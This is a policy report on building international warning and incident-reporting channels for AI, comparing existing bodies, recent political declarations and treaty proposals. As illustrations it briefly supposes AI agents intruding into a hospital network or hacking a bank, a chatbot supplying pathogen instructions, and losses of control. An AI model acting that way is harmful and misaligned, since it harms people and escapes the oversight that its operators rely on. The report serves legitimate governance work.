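The Council of Europe's older treaty on cybercrime offers a more practical channel. Each party names a contact point that police can reach at any hour, mainly to preserve electronic evidence and help with investigations. This could work well in the first hours of an AI intrusion, when investigators need a foreign company to keep its logs. China and Russia are not parties, and an accident that nobody treats as a crime might not qualify.

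### Agencies for particular kinds of harm

Some AI dangers are already covered by an international agency that receives urgent warnings. If an attacker used AI to design a pathogen and people fell ill, the country concerned would have to apply the usual four questions for deciding whether to notify WHO, whatever part AI had played. If an AI system caused a reactor accident that was likely to release radiation across a border, the 1986 nuclear convention would apply.

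These agencies would often hear too late, because their triggers concern the harm rather than the AI system. A developer might discover that its chatbot had given someone expert instructions for making a pathogen. A health ministry would probably have no clear duty to tell WHO until there was a health event to assess. It might then report the disease without knowing that AI was involved, in which case WHO would have no reason to warn other countries about the model.

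Civil aviation deals with a similar problem rather well. After an aircraft accident, the country where it happened must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, as well as the operator's country. The country responsible for the design then sends important safety information to others that have the same type of aircraft. An AI version could work like this:

1. A hospital in Kenya finds an AI agent on its network.
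2. Kenya notifies the country where the agent's developer is based.
3. That country finds the fault with the developer's help.
4. It warns every country where organisations use the same agent.

The second step depends on knowing who made the agent. Aviation investigators can usually identify an aircraft's maker from the wreckage, but Hugging Face could not identify the agent's maker for a week. The fourth step is also harder for AI, because aircraft are listed on national registers and most copies of a model are not. A developer that runs the model on its own servers will at least know who its customers are.

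### The platforms compared

The table lists the AI bodies alongside existing warning systems that could carry some AI messages. "None known" means there is no public evidence of a contact point for urgent AI warnings.

| Platform | Members | Mandate on risks | Contacts at all hours | Secrecy | Means of checking a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 independent experts | Scientific assessment | None known | Publishes its findings | Can study evidence but not demand it |
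| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discussion | None known | Mostly public | None |
| UN cyber directory | 125 states in July 2026 | Contact over cyber incidents | Named contacts, but many miss tests | No agreed message rules | None |
| OECD | 38 states | Common definitions and forms | None known | Incident monitor is public | Cannot require governments to reply |
| G7 | Seven states, with the EU | Political coordination | None known | Can meet in private | None |
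| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | Shared testing methods | None known | Some members handle confidential models | Can test a model if it has access |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | States that ratify it | Exchange of information "as appropriate" | None known | National security exemption | No inspections |
| WHO | Nearly every state | Urgent health events | Yes | Confidential messages possible | Can ask a state to verify |
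| IAEA | 136 parties to its warning convention | Nuclear accidents | Yes | Sender can request it | None under the convention |

The bodies with the strongest procedures deal with disease and radiation, while those that know most about AI are the least able to handle urgent warnings. Governments could improve this fairly easily by adding their AI institutes to the UN's cyber directory as technical contacts, which would connect specialists to a list that already includes Russia and many developing countries. This would not oblige anyone to send a message, and contacts who ignore the present tests might ignore new ones too.

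### Three calls in nine weeks

Between 21 September and 23 November 2026, political leaders issued three declarations that touched on AI warnings. The first came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* asks governments to set up shared reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also want UN members to consider a new institution that would convene governments when an AI system crossed a set level of capability.

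That trigger would be unusual because it wouldn't require anything to have gone wrong. Claude Mythos Preview would have been an obvious case in April 2026, and governments would have had time to prepare. But they would first have to agree on the levels and how to test for them, and the call specifies neither.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the French-led declaration that promises "early warning systems", followed on 9 November, at a meeting that Macron hosted. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the details, from the French presidency:

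- Governments and companies will strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control.
- They will study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation.
- Governments plan secure channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.
- Developers will make known risks public, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and have ways to shut them down.

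The whistleblower channels may prove the most useful promise for other governments, since they could reveal an incident that a company had hidden. But employees would report to their own government or another national authority, which would still have to pass the warning abroad.

On 23 November, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, issued the Bridgetown Call at the end of an AI safety summit. They asked UN members to start work on a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent testing of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. In his opening speech, Guterres also spoke of learning from serious incidents and using common terms, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

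| Declaration | Urgent alerts | Incidents | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway and Finland, 21 September | Possible meetings when models cross capability levels | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Not in the published summary; Singapore later proposed a pilot |
| Paris, 9 November | "Early warning systems" | Stronger notification of serious incidents | Not in the French presidency's summary |
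| Bridgetown, 23 November | No separate alert system reported | Cross-border reporting of serious incidents | Not in the published summaries |

Singapore's proposal is the most practical. At an online meeting about the Norwegian–Finnish call in October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that interested countries start with a pilot for sharing incidents and near misses securely. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong : AI incident reporting is one way* reports that he gave aviation as the model. A handful of countries could begin without waiting for a treaty, and they would soon learn which details officials were willing to share. Australia could contribute what it learned from the breach of the Medicare portal, which Albanese disclosed to the public two days after signing the call.

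The pilot's main difficulty is that the United States and China have not signed the call. The pilot's members could compare incidents that affected them, but they could share much less about failures inside the leading developers.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Reports differ on who signed in Paris, partly because more people attended than signed and partly because the list of signatories grew. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the most detailed early list, which came from the Canadian prime minister's office. The signatories on it are the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, the heads of ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia), and four civil society groups.

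| Date in November 2026 | Who gave the figure | Countries | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Canadian prime minister's office | 6 | 10 |
| Shortly before 23 | Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy | 17 | 10 |
| 23 | Macron | 18 | 11 |

HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* includes Gill's figures. Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to the dpa-AFX report *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Neither report lists the countries that joined after the first day.

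Global News counts Japan among the original endorsers, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that she afterwards supported closer exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. The most likely explanation is that somebody mistook her attendance for a signature. Britain and Sierra Leone also attended but are not on the first list, and the US Treasury Secretary attended too. Any of these countries except the United States might be among the later signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at the launch.

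More governments support the Norwegian–Finnish call. It began with 22 leaders, including the president of the European Commission, and Gill counted 32 states and the Commission by late November. The Bridgetown Call, by contrast, came from the summit's two hosts. Berliner Zeitung found it unclear which states formally supported it, so those who went to Barbados can't all be counted as signatories.

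### Promises without penalties

The Paris Call is voluntary, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the call's contents but objected that nobody would check whether companies kept their word. He cited the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, as evidence that voluntary standards fail, because OpenAI had not told the police about the attacker.

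One answer to this criticism is Macron's proposal, in his message to the Bridgetown summit, that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in signatories' markets. This requirement would give the promises some force, especially if large European economies joined. It would also turn a safety declaration into a trade measure, and Washington would very likely object.

The IAEA's voluntary guidelines of 1985 did not make the Soviet Union warn other states after Chernobyl, but negotiators based the binding convention on them. The Paris Call could be useful in the same way after a serious AI accident, but only if its signatories had already written down what a warning should contain and who should receive it. So far they have only promised to study a mechanism, which would leave negotiators with much less to work from.

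The first case to test the promise may already have occurred. Anthropic and OpenAI signed on 9 November, less than four weeks before they announced the weaknesses in cryptography. They had told the US government, which had not signed the call, but it is not publicly known whether they told any of the governments that had signed. They could fairly argue that a discovery is not an "incident", and that telling 18 governments would have made a leak more likely. If the early warning system is meant to cover cases like this, the signatories will have to settle both points.

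### American objections and Chinese ambitions

Under President Trump, the United States has opposed global rules on AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it and Britain declined to sign a statement that China, India, France and others supported, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* reports that Vice President JD Vance warned foreign governments against putting more pressure on American technology companies. Britain had different concerns, finding the text too vague on global governance and worrying about national security, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

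Seven months later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. At home, Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* ("Humanity must keep control of its own world") reports that he persuaded technology companies to accept a voluntary code on AI safety in September 2026.

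Washington might still join a warning system. It objects to rules that would bind American companies or give international officials power over them, and a duty to pass on warnings need not do either. The United States still belongs to the 1986 nuclear convention, it accepted an AI channel with China, and its Treasury Secretary went to Macron's meeting. WHO is a more worrying precedent, because the United States left it even though this put its access to outbreak warnings at risk. A warning system inside a larger organisation can lose a member over a dispute that has little to do with warnings.

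China presents itself as supporting international cooperation on AI, but it also wants to shape the institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the Chinese-initiated World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference describes the organization's purposes as including beneficial, safe and fair AI development. The chair's statement from that month's Shanghai meetings called for early warning, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". This language is stronger than anything in the American texts, but it doesn't specify what China would tell other countries about an accident at a Chinese company.

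The new organisation could become a second centre for AI warnings, which might appeal to countries in Africa and Asia that cannot join the Western groups. But each centre might then receive warnings mainly from its own side. If a Chinese AI agent attacked a bank in France, the facts might reach 29 governments in one organisation while the institutes that could analyse the agent belonged to the other. A shared message format would reduce the problem, because a government that belonged to both could forward a warning without rewriting it.

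Gill and Renata Dwan have pointed out that neither the United States nor China supported some earlier central safety initiatives, according to Berliner Zeitung. The newspaper found no sign that either had pledged support for the Bridgetown Call. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to the summit, and organisers expected Chinese experts. Both countries seem willing to listen to these discussions, but other governments can't assume that they will report anything.

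### From a framework to a treaty

Guterres wants governments to write their risk framework within a year, with "credible" independent oversight. Gill describes it as a structure that would help each country build its own safety system, not a treaty or a regulation. This modest aim makes agreement more likely. Common terms and comparable tests would also make warnings easier to understand. But a framework could do all this without requiring any government to send warnings.

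Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He has said he will urge his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI, but the successor may have other priorities. Guterres has also proposed a fund for training and equipment with initial pledges of about $3 billion, though the Bridgetown declaration names no donors.

The money would matter for warnings because many countries have nobody to act on them. Gill cited figures from the *World Development Report 2026* showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Most low-income countries must therefore have none. Mottley said a small state may understand a warning but still be unable to stop the AI system. She wants governments to be able to switch off any AI they buy, and developers to pay if their agents hack a bank in Barbados.

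Scientists from China and the West asked for more at a September 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, where they called for agreements on emergency preparedness. National AI safety authorities would register models, share incident reports, agree on warning signs that required action, and prepare a joint plan for severe incidents. This is close to a full notification system. It is encouraging that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on it, but neither the Chinese nor the US government has adopted it.

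Others want an agency like the IAEA, an idea Guterres supports. Norway and Finland suggest an institution that could develop into one, since it would set standards and enable verification. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a milder proposal at the G7 summit. He asked for an international forum that would agree on testing standards, give impartial analysis of risks and help countries cooperate.

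An AI agency would not automatically produce warnings. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its members did not accept a duty to report accidents until 1986. Its inspectors, who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, work separately from the centre that relays accident reports. AI negotiators could copy the relay centre first. An AI version would need a small staff, secure communications and a list of contacts, which are much easier to agree on than inspections of private companies.

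*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most ambitious plan. The institute, an American non-profit, thinks AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. The draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI. Its main limits are on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations.

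| Training computation | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No approval needed |

By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit. Governments would find the specialised chips needed for such work and monitor how owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

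Such a treaty would be useful for warnings because it could provide independent evidence. Inspectors could notice a forbidden training run that a government had not reported, much as air filters pick up an undeclared radioactive release. They would be less likely to notice the theft of a model. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train but can run on a single H100 chip, so a thief could use a model of that size while staying far below the chip limit.

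Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information and that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. A related campaign, Red Lines, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left they had agreed on none. A warning system should not wait for these larger agreements, because two governments that disagree about whether to halt AI development can still both want to know about a stolen model.

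### How ready 24 countries are

On any platform, the usefulness of a warning will depend on the national offices that send and receive it. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed such offices and other preparations in 24 countries. Researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the work. They used public information available by 31 August 2026 to place each country in a tier on 22 indicators. The top two tiers, S and A, mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

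| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 | 67% |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 | 58% |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 | 29% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 | 25% |

Twice as many countries take part in international AI mechanisms as have stable arrangements for notifying others, apparently because joining a meeting is easier than staffing an office. The low score for incident reporting is just as important.

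The position looks worse for a warning between two particular countries, because both need working arrangements. Both countries have stable notification arrangements in only 21 (7 × 6 ÷ 2) of the 276 possible pairs among 24 countries (24 × 23 ÷ 2), or about 8%.

These figures are only a rough guide. Public evidence will miss confidential arrangements between intelligence services, such as the one through which the United States briefed Britain about cryptography. It may also overstate the preparedness of a country that has good procedures on paper but never uses them. The sample has 13 high-income countries and only three from the lower-middle- and low-income groups, so the world as a whole is probably less prepared than the figures suggest. The cut-off date also came before all three political calls and the US–China agreement. Those may eventually improve the scores, although signing them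 does not by itself create a duty office.

The assessment recommends linking incident reporting with emergency response and holding multinational exercises like those in public health. It also suggests that incident reports draw on the OECD's common framework. This suggestion is notable because it comes from a Beijing-based organisation, and China is not an OECD member. Governments may be able to agree on a format for warnings even if they can't agree on who should run the system.
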